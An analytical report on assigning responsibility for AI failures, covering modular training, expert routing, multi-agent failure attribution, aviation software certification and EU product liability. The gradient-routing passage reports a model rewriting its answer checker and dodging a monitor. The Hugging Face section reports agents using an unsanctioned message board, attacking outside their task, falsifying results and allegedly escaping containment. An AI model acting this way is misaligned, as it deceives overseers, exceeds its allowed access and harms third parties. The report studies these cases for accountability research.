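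In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp each its own removable module. They scored the results by compute ratio, the fraction of its training that an ordinary model needs to predict text on a subject as well as the tested model does. When only half of the text was labelled, subjects scored 0.60 after their modules were removed, compared with 0.85 when the labelled text was instead filtered out before training. General knowledge of English also helps a model predict a virology paper, so a score of 0.60 does not mean that 60% of the virology remained.

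This design deliberately allows some leakage. In the main experiment, each batch of specialist text had a 50% chance of also changing the shared weights. Raising that chance makes the model better at the subject but the module less separable. Roland and colleagues tested models of up to 5 billion parameters and found that removal was more complete in larger models. They warn that subjects that overlap heavily may be impossible to separate by any method.

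The same idea can isolate unwanted behaviour. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), Ward, Hu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on an arithmetic game in which it could cheat by rewriting the program that checked its answers. An automatic monitor caught only one of several ways to cheat. Penalising the attempts it caught led the model to cheat in another way about 26% of the time. Ward and colleagues instead let the flagged attempts change only a removable set of extra neurons. The model used the detectable cheat on up to 38% of attempts before these neurons were removed, and hardly cheated at all afterwards.

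The problems they describe apply to the whole family of methods. Unflagged attempts change both the removable neurons and the ones that stay, so deleting the removable neurons can erase a useful skill or leave undetected cheating in place. A developer who had steered pharmacology into one module could switch it off to see whether it contributed to the bad medical answer. But removing the module would be a poor repair, because the chatbot would also lose the correct things it had learned about drugs.

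### Errors that come from the router

The router limits how much an expert affects an answer, even when the expert has a clear subject and a known owner. Suppose a model like FlexOlmo combines a public expert with one from a hospital and one from a company that runs an internet forum. A user types "can i take my cold tabs with the headache ones". The hidden state is (0.6, 0.8), where the first number reflects medical content and the second a chatty style. All the numbers here are invented, and the router's scores for the two added experts are lowered by 0.1.

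| Expert | Router row | Score | Effect on the answer "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.70 | 0 |
| Hospital | (1.5, 0.2) | 0.96 | −2.0 |
| Forum | (0.3, 1.4) | 1.20 | 0 |

The rest of the network gives "safe" a lead of 0.5 over a warning. If the router picks only one expert, it picks the forum's, which doesn't change the lead, so the chatbot says the medicines are safe together. With the hospital's expert, the lead would have been −1.5 and the user would have got the warning.

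No expert made a mistake. The forum's data had nothing to do with medicines, and the hospital's expert, which had the right information, was never used. Either row of the router is also hard to fault, since each correctly outscored the public expert on text that suited it. The error arose from comparing the two rows, which neither owner could do during training. Shi and colleagues recognise this weakness and use the handicap as a partial remedy.

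Using two experts at once fixes the answer but creates a different difficulty. If the router's weights for the two add up to 1, the hospital's is

$$w = \frac{e^{0.96}}{e^{0.96} + e^{1.20}} \approx 0.44$$

and the lead of "safe" is $0.5 - 2.0 \times 0.44 = -0.38$, so the chatbot gives the warning. Now suppose the forum company releases an update whose row scores 2.5 on the same question. The hospital's weight falls to 0.18, the lead rises to 0.15, and the false reassurance returns. The hospital's expert computes exactly what it did before. Its output is separable, in the sense that anyone can run it alone and inspect the result, but its contribution to the answer depends on the other experts.

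Routing alone can matter this much in real models. When Shi and colleagues tuned FlexOlmo's router and left every expert unchanged, the average score rose from 51.3 to 52.4, but the mathematics score fell from 52.1 to 48.5. At least a few mathematics questions in every hundred must have gone from right to wrong. In the model that Morrison and colleagues built, the mathematics score was 56.2 with all five experts active on each token, 55.1 with four and 19.5 with three. The mathematics expert was the same throughout, so the loss came from which experts the router selected or how it mixed them.

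An investigator can check for this kind of error by overriding the router so that the chatbot uses the hospital's expert. If the chatbot then gives the warning, the routing was at fault. If it still says "safe", the investigator next checks the hospital's expert and the shared layers. The test makes more sense here than in a standard MoE model, where no expert is the right one for a question about medicines. It is still laborious, because FlexOlmo chooses four of eight experts separately in each of 32 layers, and forcing a choice in one layer changes the input to later layers.

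Whoever merged the experts is most plausibly responsible for a routing error, since that organisation decided how many experts to use at once and whether to tune the router. The modules that Roland and colleagues built do not have this problem, because they have no learned router. An operator switches each module on or off for a given user, and a record of those settings would show whether somebody had left out the module needed to answer the question.

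## Finding the agent that caused a failure

A company could also build its medical chatbot as a team of agents, with a searcher that looks up the two medicines, a verifier that checks what the searcher found, and a writer that answers the user. These agents seem to be much better units of responsibility than experts or attention heads, because the developer gives each one a role in plain language and the agents pass text to one another. An investigator can therefore read both what an agent was supposed to do and what it did.

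Unlike the parts inside a network, an agent has a written role that investigators can judge it against. If the verifier's instructions tell it to check every medical claim against a reliable source, and it approves a false one, it has failed at its task, as a faulty brake valve does. The investigator can also test the verifier roughly as a mechanic tests a valve, by running it again on the same input. Its output may vary, so one test is not enough, but a verifier that approves the false claim in nine runs out of ten clearly has a problem.

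### One model in several roles

Agents with different roles are often the same model under different instructions. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected failures from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm assembled 126 of these systems, and all of their agents ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

Sharing a model makes it harder to separate one agent's errors from another's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the searcher reports a false fact in 10% of cases and the verifier misses 10% of the false facts it sees. If the two fail independently, both fail in 1% of cases. But if both run on the same model, and it has learned something false about a drug, the verifier might miss 60% of the searcher's errors, and the figure rises to 6%. The log would then show two mistakes by different agents, although they had the same cause. An investigator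 could check for this by running the verifier on a different model and seeing whether it catches the error.

Some evidence suggests that copies of a model tend to judge alike. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asked language models to find the faulty steps in agents' logs. Repeated runs of one model disagreed with each other much less than different models did.

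Sharing a model also affects the third condition, independent repair. An engineer can rewrite the verifier's instructions without changing the searcher. But if the fault is in the model, retraining it changes every agent that uses it.

### The decisive error

Zhang and colleagues' collection, Who&When, contains 184 logs of failed attempts at questions from two existing tests of AI assistants. 126 of the logs came from the generated systems, and the other 58 came from Magentic-One, a hand-built system whose five agents include one that plans and one that browses the web.

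For each log, specialists recorded which agent was responsible for the failure, at which step, and why. The definition they worked from is counterfactual. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if a run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let $\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the run as it would have gone if agent $i$ had acted correctly at step $t$. The agent's mistake is a decisive error if

$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0$$

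If a run contains several decisive errors, the earliest one counts as the cause.

After correcting step $t$, Zhang and colleagues leave the earlier steps alone but adjust the later ones "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this would make almost any mistake decisive, because a run in which every later agent acts correctly will usually succeed. If the searcher misspelled a drug's name at step 1, fixed the spelling at step 2 and reported a false fact at step 3, the misspelling would count as the cause. The specialists evidently did not read the definition this way, since they looked for the most serious mistakes. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) uses a more sensible version, correcting one step and letting the run continue from there.

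In either version, the labels rest on expert judgement about what would have happened. Three specialists divided the logs among themselves and marked the labels they were unsure about, which were 15 to 30% of each person's total. They discussed those until all three agreed, and then each checked another's work. This took about 84 hours, a little under half an hour per log. In many logs several agents had made mistakes, and Zhang and colleagues admit that choosing the most serious mistake could be subjective.

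They then tested whether GPT-4o could find the same agents and steps. It was best at naming the agent when it read the whole log at once, and was right 53.5% of the time, compared with about 21% for random guessing. It was best at naming the step when it read the log one step at a time and stopped at the first one it judged to be a mistake, but it was right only 14.2% of the time, compared with about 12% for random guessing. In the longest logs, of 93 steps or more, its accuracy on the step fell almost to zero.

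The methods were more useful when their results were added up across many failures. All of them correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often at fault in Magentic-One. A developer can use these totals to decide which agent to improve first, but they are little help in investigating a single bad answer.

### How far people disagree

The specialists who labelled Who&When had to settle on one answer for each log. In and colleagues instead asked three people with at least five years' experience in AI to work through 289 logs separately and mark every step they thought had helped to cause the failure. Of the steps that at least one person marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%.

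Their explanation is that people have different ideas of how the run should have gone. One analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another thinks it acceptable to start by writing code, so they find fault with different steps. On this view, several attributions can be valid at once. That is plausible, but some of the disagreement may arise because analysts overlook steps in a long log, or because some are quicker than others to call a weak step a failure. The percentages don't distinguish these cases from real differences of opinion.

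Agreement seems to be higher when people share a rule and have to choose one step. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) introduced a benchmark called TraceElephant. Before any discussion, agreement among its specialists was 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. The two studies set different tasks, so their figures are not directly comparable. TraceElephant's definition of the responsible step also settles some of the questions that In and colleagues left to each analyst, and people can agree on a rule without discovering anything more about the failure.

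Incomplete logs also make failures hard to assign. The logs in Who&When record what each agent wrote but not everything it read, and Chen and colleagues judge that in at least 21% of the cases, a developer could not reliably assign the failure from such a log. In the medical example, the log might show that the verifier approved the false claim, but not that it had received a one-line summary that left out the searcher's warning. The verifier may have done its job properly with the information it had.

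### The best results in 2026

TraceElephant therefore records each agent's full input and instructions as well as its output, for 220 failures in three systems. The best method that only reads these records identified the right agent in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. When Chen and colleagues gave the same method only the outputs, those figures fell to 54% and 17%.

TraceElephant also lets an investigator rerun a system from a chosen step with something changed. This raised the scores to 66.7% for identifying the agent and 33.3% for identifying the step, which is about seven more correct steps out of 220. All these figures are for searchers who knew the correct answer to the task, as someone investigating a known medical error would. Without that answer, the best scores were 60.6% for the agent and 27.6% for the step.

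The method that Liao and colleagues published in October 2026 has the best results on Who&When itself for identifying the step that caused the failure. It starts from the wrong final answer and works backwards through the steps that supplied the information. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without making progress. From these it shortlists up to four mistakes, and a language model judges whether correcting each one would have made the run succeed.

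*ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest figures, on another test set called TracerTraj. It trains a network to combine evidence about each step with evidence about the agent that took it.

| Test set | Systems or labels | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 58 logs from a hand-built system | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Who&When | 126 logs from generated systems | 66.7% | 50.0% |
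| TraceElephant | 220 failures, with full inputs and reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| TracerTraj | Labels from an automated process | 81.0% | 63.3% |

TracerTraj's labels come from software that replays runs with corrections and plants errors in them. A planted error has a definite location, which an ordinary failure may not have. TracerTraj may also be easier in general than Who&When. A language model that reads the whole log at once finds the right step 20.5% of the time on TracerTraj, compared with about 9% on Who&When in 2025, though some of that gap could be due to differences between the language models.

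The Who&When results also need some caution. On the hand-built system, Liao and colleagues beat the previous best score for naming the step by 3.45 percentage points, which is two logs out of 58. For naming the agent in generated systems, an earlier method, CHIEF, still scores higher, at 68.8%. Liao and colleagues got their best scores with GPT-4o, and three newer open-weight models did worse. These results don't show how well the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

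Only the specialists' label counts as correct in these scores, so a method gets no credit for picking a step that another specialist would have defended. Some of the counted errors may therefore be reasonable disagreements. Language models did far better than chance when In and colleagues scored them on how well they ranked the steps that any of three specialists had marked. That test is easier, though, and a ranking isn't enough for someone who has to name one agent.

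### Three rules for one failure

Suppose the searcher wrongly reports at step 3 that the two medicines do not interact. The verifier passes the claim at step 5, and the writer tells the user at step 7 that the medicines are safe together. If any one of the three had acted differently, the user would not have read the false statement. Each agent therefore has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the Shapley value would divide the failure equally among them, so the causal facts give an investigator no reason to single out one agent.

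Under the rule Zhang and colleagues use, the searcher is at fault because its mistake is the earliest one whose correction would have prevented the failure.

Chen and colleagues look instead for the step at which failure became inevitable:

$$t^* = \min\{\,t : \text{every possible continuation after step } t \text{ fails}\,\}$$

After step 3 the run could still have succeeded, because the verifier might have rejected the claim. That chance was gone after step 5, so the verifier is at fault. But the writer could also have looked up the medicines, so if "possible" covered everything an agent was able to do, failure would not have been inevitable until step 7. Chen and colleagues avoid this result by asking whether a later agent was explicitly responsible for checking and correcting the mistake. The writer was not, so its failure to check does not count.

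A third approach is to allow several culprits. *VerifyMAS* (Qiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) defines the answer as a set of pairs, each consisting of an agent and a type of error. Here the set would contain the searcher with its false report and the verifier with its missed check. The approach also suits what the paper calls global errors, which show up only when someone reads several agents' logs together. For example, if the searcher looked up doses for adults and the writer assumed that the patient was a child, neither agent's log would look wrong by itself.

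All three rules depend on what the developer told the agents to do. The agents could produce exactly the same text under any of the following instructions, but the culprit changes:

| Instructions | Earliest decisive error | Failure becomes inevitable | Several culprits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher finds reliable facts, verifier checks them, writer writes up what the verifier passes | Searcher | Verifier | Searcher and verifier |
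| The same, but the verifier checks only spelling and layout | Searcher | Searcher | Searcher |
| Verifier checks only spelling and layout, writer checks the facts before publishing | Searcher | Writer | Searcher and writer |
| Searcher reports what web pages say without judging it, verifier checks the facts, writer writes up what the verifier passes | Verifier | Verifier | Verifier |

In the last row, the searcher accurately reported a false claim from a web page, as its instructions required. It made no mistake, so even the earliest-error rule does not select it. The definition in Who&When is less purely causal than it looks, because it applies only to mistakes, and identifying a mistake requires knowing what the agent should have done.

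Liao and colleagues' method has the same dependence. When correcting any one of several steps would have prevented the failure, the method uses preset principles to choose the responsible agent. These distinguish, for instance, the agent that wrote a bad plan from the agent that carried it out. The principles are reasonable, but researchers chose them, and other reasonable principles would assign some failures to different agents.

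When the instructions do not say who checks the facts, the analyst has to decide who should have done it, which may be one reason the specialists disagreed so often. A developer can prevent some of these disputes by writing clear duties in advance, but can also write duties that no agent can fulfil. For example, if the verifier is instructed to guarantee every claim but has no access to a medical database, it will be at fault under the second rule whenever a claim turns out to be false, though it would be more sensible to blame the developer's design.

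### The break-in at Hugging Face

Some agents have no assigned division of labour. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) studied the agents' conduct for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of a single internal research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

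Nearly all the agents shared the same weights, but the investigators could tell them apart because each had its own transcript and chose its own name. Using about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues could trace almost any message on the board to the agent that wrote it. A name usually belonged to one agent throughout, but there were some cases of mistaken identity. In one case, an agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action that nobody wanted. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically, and at least 19 published keys for this purpose.

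The transcripts cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. About 7% of them contain results that the agents falsified, although every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test. The material was far too long for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI models to analyse it, and the models made errors that went unnoticed for some time. Even so, the second condition, separable contribution, is fairly well met here if it means establishing what each agent did.

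It is harder to say which agent caused the attack. OpenAI had given the agents test tasks but no roles in a joint project, so they divided the work among themselves. One prominent coordinator sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and the agents that accepted these often passed parts of the work to others. Of 30 agents the investigators sampled at random, 9 had at some point received work that originated with this coordinator. Yet it was not one of the main coordinators of the attack on Hugging Face.

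The earliest-error rule might point to the agent that set up the message board. But other agents had started a different board about five hours earlier, and according to OpenAI, agents had been using such boards during training since May. If that agent had never run, another copy of the same model could well have done the same thing. Layers that compensate for each other pose a similar difficulty.

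The rule that allows several culprits fits better. The test's instructions limited the agents to one specified method, so each of the 700 or so that joined the attack departed from its instructions, and they did so despite recognising that the attack was outside their task. But nearly all of them were copies of one model, so a list of 700 culprits gives an engineer little to repair except the model, the test and the safeguards around it, which they all shared.

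California's lawsuit is about the company. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Associated Press). He alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards, and that this makes it a public nuisance under state law. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them. The suit also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*) and alleges that its experimental agents escaped containment more than 80 times (Katz, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory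 has identified.

As Boone describes them, these claims concern OpenAI's own conduct, so the state might not need to show which agent started the attack or how much each one contributed. A reliable record of what the agents did could still serve as evidence. But METR and OpenAI agreed to exclude the effectiveness of the company's safeguards from the investigation, so the detailed account of individual agents doesn't settle how effective those safeguards were, which is the central question in the suit.

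## Aviation rules that trace code to requirements

When a team of agents fails, which one is blamed depends on what the developer told each agent to do. DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software, goes further and requires a written purpose for every piece of code. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept the standard. It dates from 2011, and its predecessor dates from 1992, when it was safe to assume that a programmer had written whatever code a computer ran.

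### A link for every line

Under DO-178C, developers start with requirements for the whole system. They refine these into high-level requirements for the software, then into low-level requirements detailed enough to program from, and finally into code. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, explains that developers must trace every requirement to code and tests, and all code back to a requirement. Code with no requirement behind it counts against the developer even if it works correctly.

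Suppose an aircraft must warn its crew if they descend below 500 feet without lowering the landing gear, and must otherwise stay silent. A programmer could write:

```
1  warn = False
2  if height < 500 and not gear_down:
3      warn = True
```

Lines 2 and 3 implement the first requirement, and line 1 implements the second. If the aircraft lands on its belly without a warning, an investigator can trace the requirement to the lines that should have produced the warning.

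Developers write tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code those tests exercised. DO-178C uses three measures of this structural coverage, and the strictness depends on how bad a failure could be:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Strictest coverage required |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Each condition in a decision changes the outcome by itself (MC/DC) |
| B | Hazardous | Every decision comes out both true and false |
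| C | Major | Every statement runs |
| D | Minor | None |
| E | No effect on safety | None |

MC/DC stands for modified condition/decision coverage. For the landing gear code, it takes three tests:

| Test | Height | Gear | Correct result | Result if line 2 said "or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 feet | Up | Warning | Warning |
| 2 | 300 feet | Down | Silence | Warning |
| 3 | 800 feet | Up | Silence | Warning |

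Test 1 runs every line, which is enough for level C, but it would miss the mistake in the last column. With test 2 added, the decision in line 2 is true in one test and false in the other. Test 3 completes MC/DC, because test 2 differs from test 1 only in gear, test 3 differs from test 1 only in height, and each change alters the result.

Suppose somebody left in a fourth line that silences the warning below 50 feet. No test goes that low, so the coverage report shows an instruction that never ran, and the trace records show no requirement for it. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) explain in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* that structural coverage is used because it can reveal functions that nobody asked for, or gaps in the requirements and tests.

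### Why a weight has no link

A network trained on recorded landings could learn to give the same warning. The code that runs it might also take three lines:

```
1  for W, b in layers:
2      x = W @ x + b
3      x = arctan(x)
```

Here `x` starts as a list of instrument readings, `W` and `b` hold one layer's weights, and arctan is a smooth function that limits each neuron's output. The code traces to a requirement to multiply, add and apply arctan, but it contains nothing about height or landing gear. Only the numbers in `W` and `b`, which a training algorithm chose, make this network a landing gear warning. Dmitriev and colleagues consider it practically impossible to trace such numbers to particular functions.

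Structural coverage fails for a related reason. Any input runs all three lines, so one test achieves full coverage, and it would do so even if every weight were random.

Some networks do contain decisions, since a ReLU neuron's cut-off at zero is a small "if" statement. Cheng, Diehl and colleagues argue in *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (2017) that this makes MC/DC intractable, because 100 neurons have $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible combinations of active and inactive states. That seems too pessimistic, since MC/DC would only require tests to show each neuron both active and inactive. But a developer who achieved this coverage would still not know what any of the neurons was for.

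Mixture-of-experts models are a partial exception, because a report that counted experts instead of lines could reveal one that no test had used.

DO-178C also has a category for files of numbers that change what software does, such as configuration tables. To put a network's weights in this category, where they seem to fit naturally, the developer would have to verify all the behaviour that results from them. Dmitriev and colleagues rule this out for a large network.

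### Tying neurons to features

Cheng and colleagues worked on self-driving cars, where certification relies on similar principles. They proposed replacing the trace from requirement to code with a trace from each neuron to a feature, meaning the conditions that activate the neuron. Their test case was a network that takes 84 inputs about a car and its surroundings on a motorway and suggests how the car should move. They reported that existing techniques made such a network only partly understandable.

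Later research on polysemantic neurons makes full success look unlikely. A neuron that responded to both a car on the left and a bend in the road would need two links, and a reviewer could never be sure there wasn't a third. Even an unambiguous link would fall short of what DO-178C requires, because it would show that a neuron detects a car on the left, while the requirement is about what the network does when one is there.

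Replacing neurons with features from sparse autoencoders, the obvious choice today, would still leave the activity those features miss with no link to a requirement. Reviewers under DO-178C look for this kind of unexplained remainder.

Another part of the proposal, formal verification, has held up better. It proves a limit on a network's output for every input in a given range. Cheng and colleagues used it to seek a guarantee that the network would never suggest a high leftward speed when another vehicle was on the left. For the largest network they tried, a computer took about three hours to prove that the suggested speed could not exceed 3 metres per second, though it ran out of time looking for the exact maximum. The proof treats the network as a whole, so it doesn't depend on any neuron having a meaning.

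### Counting the network as the design

Dmitriev and colleagues try to fit the trained network into the existing DO-178C by treating it as the low-level requirements, the detailed design from which programmers write code. A network is a list of simple calculations, so the step from design to code is easy to trace. The gap in tracing is now one step higher, between the network and the written requirements it is supposed to meet.

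This gap doesn't matter at level D, because DO-178C sets no objectives there for low-level requirements. A network can therefore meet the standard without anyone explaining its weights, and one has come close. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report that the FAA and Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, agreed on how to show compliance for a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots.

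Level C is harder because low-level requirements also need their own links and tests. *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) attempts level C with a system that finds and reads airport signs in images from a camera on the aircraft. The system would be level D if it only displayed the signs to pilots. It is level C because it was meant to warn the crew or brake automatically, for instance if the aircraft was about to cross a holding position without permission.

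They used two networks with different designs. Different people built them, in different programming languages, and trained them on images from different flight simulators. A monitor compares the results and withholds the output if the networks name different signs or place the sign too far apart. It measures the second kind of disagreement by drawing a box around the sign for each network and computing

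$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area inside both boxes}}{\text{area inside at least one box}}$$

The networks have to reach a score of 0.32, a threshold chosen to keep the system available more than 95% of the time. This is fairly lenient. If the two boxes are the same size but one is shifted sideways by half its width, the score is $0.5/1.5 \approx 0.33$, and the output is accepted.

Dmitriev and colleagues analysed 23 objectives for level C. The system met 14 directly and 4 through tests run on the networks instead of the final code. For the other 5, including traceability and statement coverage, they argue that the second network and the monitor compensate for the evidence that nobody can produce. These additions do not supply the missing links between code and requirements.

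How good a substitute it is depends on how many errors the two networks share, as with two agents that run on one model. The developers here did far more to prevent shared errors, but both sets of images follow the same written requirements, which ask for scenes at dawn, in the morning, in the afternoon and at dusk, and none at night. If an aircraft used the system at night, both networks might make the same mistake, and the monitor would not catch it.

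The monitor also cannot identify which network is wrong when the two results differ. An investigator would have to compare both results with the actual sign.

Traceability survived only in the image data. The team tagged each image with the requirements it served, so 48 images, for example, link to the requirement for snow. If the system kept misreading signs in snow, an investigator could look up those 48 images and ask whether they were enough.

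### EASA's larger unit

EASA has built its approach around this kind of evidence. Aviation Today (2021) quotes the agency's proposal to shift assurance towards the data and "the learning and its verification". EASA calls this learning assurance, which means taking planned steps to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the product meets its requirements.

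The product here is the AI/ML constituent, which is one or more trained models together with the software that prepares their inputs and processes their outputs, all serving one function. For the runway signs, it would include the networks and the code that adjusts the camera image for them. Requirements apply to the constituent as a whole, and nobody has to divide them among its neurons or layers.

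Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, describe the process in detail. In outline, developers:

1. State what the constituent must do and in what conditions.
2. Collect and label data for those conditions, with separate sets for training, validation and testing.
3. Choose the candidate networks and the measures of success, then train until one network performs best.
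4. Evaluate that network on the test data and study where it fails.
5. Convert it to run on the aircraft's computer and check that the conversion has not made it worse.
6. Check independently that the data met the requirements and that the team used them properly.

The trace now runs from each version of the model back to its training runs and data, because a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process" behind it, as EASA (2026) wrote in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific regulators.

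These rules are not yet final. EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI in November 2025. Comments closed in March 2026, and the agency had not yet responded to them in September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that EASA planned to issue it in 2026, but Ryan still described it as a future step. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft of its third guidance paper, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that work with no human present.

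The industry standard, ARP6983/ED-324, is also late. SAE International and EUROCAE, the American and European standards bodies, are writing it together. Their August 2025 presentation, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a publication target of June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. Like EASA's guidance, the draft takes the constituent as its unit. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that the first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for A and B. EASA also will not accept constituents at levels A and B at first.

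### What a larger unit can hide

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, has objected to this approach. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the association says that labelling a system "AI" does not make a lower level of understanding acceptable. It objects to "black box" systems whose decisions nobody can follow.

In the landing gear example, which uses ordinary code, anyone who reads the program can see the line that silences the warning below 50 feet. A network could learn a similar exception, such as giving no warning in a strong crosswind. Neither the trace records nor a coverage report would reveal this exception, so only a test in a strong crosswind would expose it.

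Testing can make such habits less likely but cannot rule them out. If a network passes $n$ independent tests without an error, its true error rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. After 3,000 such tests, the limit is 0.1%. This limit applies only to conditions like those in the tests. A fault that appears once in 100,000 landings would have a 97% chance of not appearing in any of the 3,000 tests.

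People can assign a failure to a unit without understanding how it works inside. A mechanic who replaces a leaking brake valve does not need to know which flaw in the metal caused the leak. The first condition holds because the constituent's function is written down. The second mostly holds because engineers can run the constituent alone on recorded inputs, and EASA wants such recordings kept for accident investigations. The fourth holds because a named company applies for approval, and the FAA says in its roadmap that accountability must rest with designers and developers.

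The constituent is weakest on independent repair. Engineers can replace the whole constituent with a retrained one, but retraining to correct one error may introduce others anywhere in its behaviour. When a programmer changes line 2 of the landing gear code, the trace records show which requirements and tests the change affects. After retraining, the developer has to assume that the change could affect all of them.

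The reply also depends on what kind of evidence the developer provides. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned about the draft standard's emphasis on the development process. The agency would rather see measurements of the finished model, such as its expected error and how much its output shifts when an input changes slightly. The motorway networks support the FAA's view. Cheng and colleagues trained several of them on the same data, and the highest leftward speed that a network could suggest with a vehicle on the left ranged from 0.47 to 2.11 metres per second. The networks differed in size, but a record of the data would not have shown which one was safest, so someone had to analyse each finished network.

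Evidence about process and behaviour therefore seems a reasonable basis for approval at levels C and D, where a failure has limited effects and a pilot or a second system can often catch it. The pilots' objection still applies at levels A and B, because a fault that appears once in 100,000 landings is far too common if it can destroy an aircraft.

The medical chatbot would be hard to treat as a constituent, even though its developer could draw a boundary around the whole model. The runway sign team could list the airports, weather and distances that their images had to cover. A chatbot's users can ask about any medicines in any words, so its developer has no comparable list to use when collecting data or judging whether the tests were enough.

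## European liability for defective components

Suppose the user takes the two medicines together and ends up in hospital with internal bleeding. No regulator had approved the chatbot the way EASA approves aircraft software, but the user can still seek compensation. In the European Union, the new Product Liability Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) will govern many such claims. It replaces a 1985 directive, expressly counts software as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not careless.

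### Proving a defect from the outside

The user must prove that the chatbot was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. Damage includes death, physical injury and medically recognised harm to psychological health. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including how the manufacturer presented the product, how people would foreseeably use it, and whether it can keep learning after release.

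This test applies to the behaviour of the whole product. The user could ask the chatbot the same question 50 times and show that it gave the false reassurance 30 times. It would not matter whether an attention head, an expert or layer 18 caused the error, and proving that each part was working normally would not help the company.

The company might argue that the false answer is information, not a product. Recital 13, as reproduced by Lexaris, counts software as a product however people access it, including over the internet, but excludes information such as the content of e-books. The user could reply that the defect is in the software that generated the answer. The user's argument seems better, because the same recital treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers, and text is most of what a chatbot produces. But the recital does not mention generated text, so the courts will have to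 settle the point.

In Recital 3, the Council of the EU and the European Parliament acknowledge that growing technical complexity makes it hard for injured people to gather evidence. Once a claim is plausible, Article 9 therefore lets a court order the company to disclose relevant evidence, in an understandable form if necessary. If the company fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective.

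Article 10(4) covers cases where the evidence is available but still too hard to interpret. The court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if the user meets two requirements:

1. Proving the point is excessively difficult, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity.
2. The user shows that the point is likely.

For example, the company may have replaced the model since the accident, so nobody can reproduce the answer with the current version. The user might then have only a saved conversation and some internal records that even specialists cannot interpret. Under the new rule, this obscurity helps the user, although the company can still rebut the presumption.

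Article 11(1)(e) gives the company a defence if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The defect here is the false reassurance, which a tester could have discovered by asking about the two medicines, even though nobody can fully explain how neural networks work.

### When and where the rules apply

The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Many guides still give the original wording, "after 9 December". The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrected the date, and the correction appeared in the EU's Official Journal in May 2026. The old directive continues to cover products released before 9 December, so under the original wording neither directive would have covered a product released on the 9th.

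EU countries have until 9 December to write the rules into national law, and many will be late. In late summer, the law firm Reed Smith reported in *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) that three countries (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) had finished. Twelve others had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) had made no known public progress.

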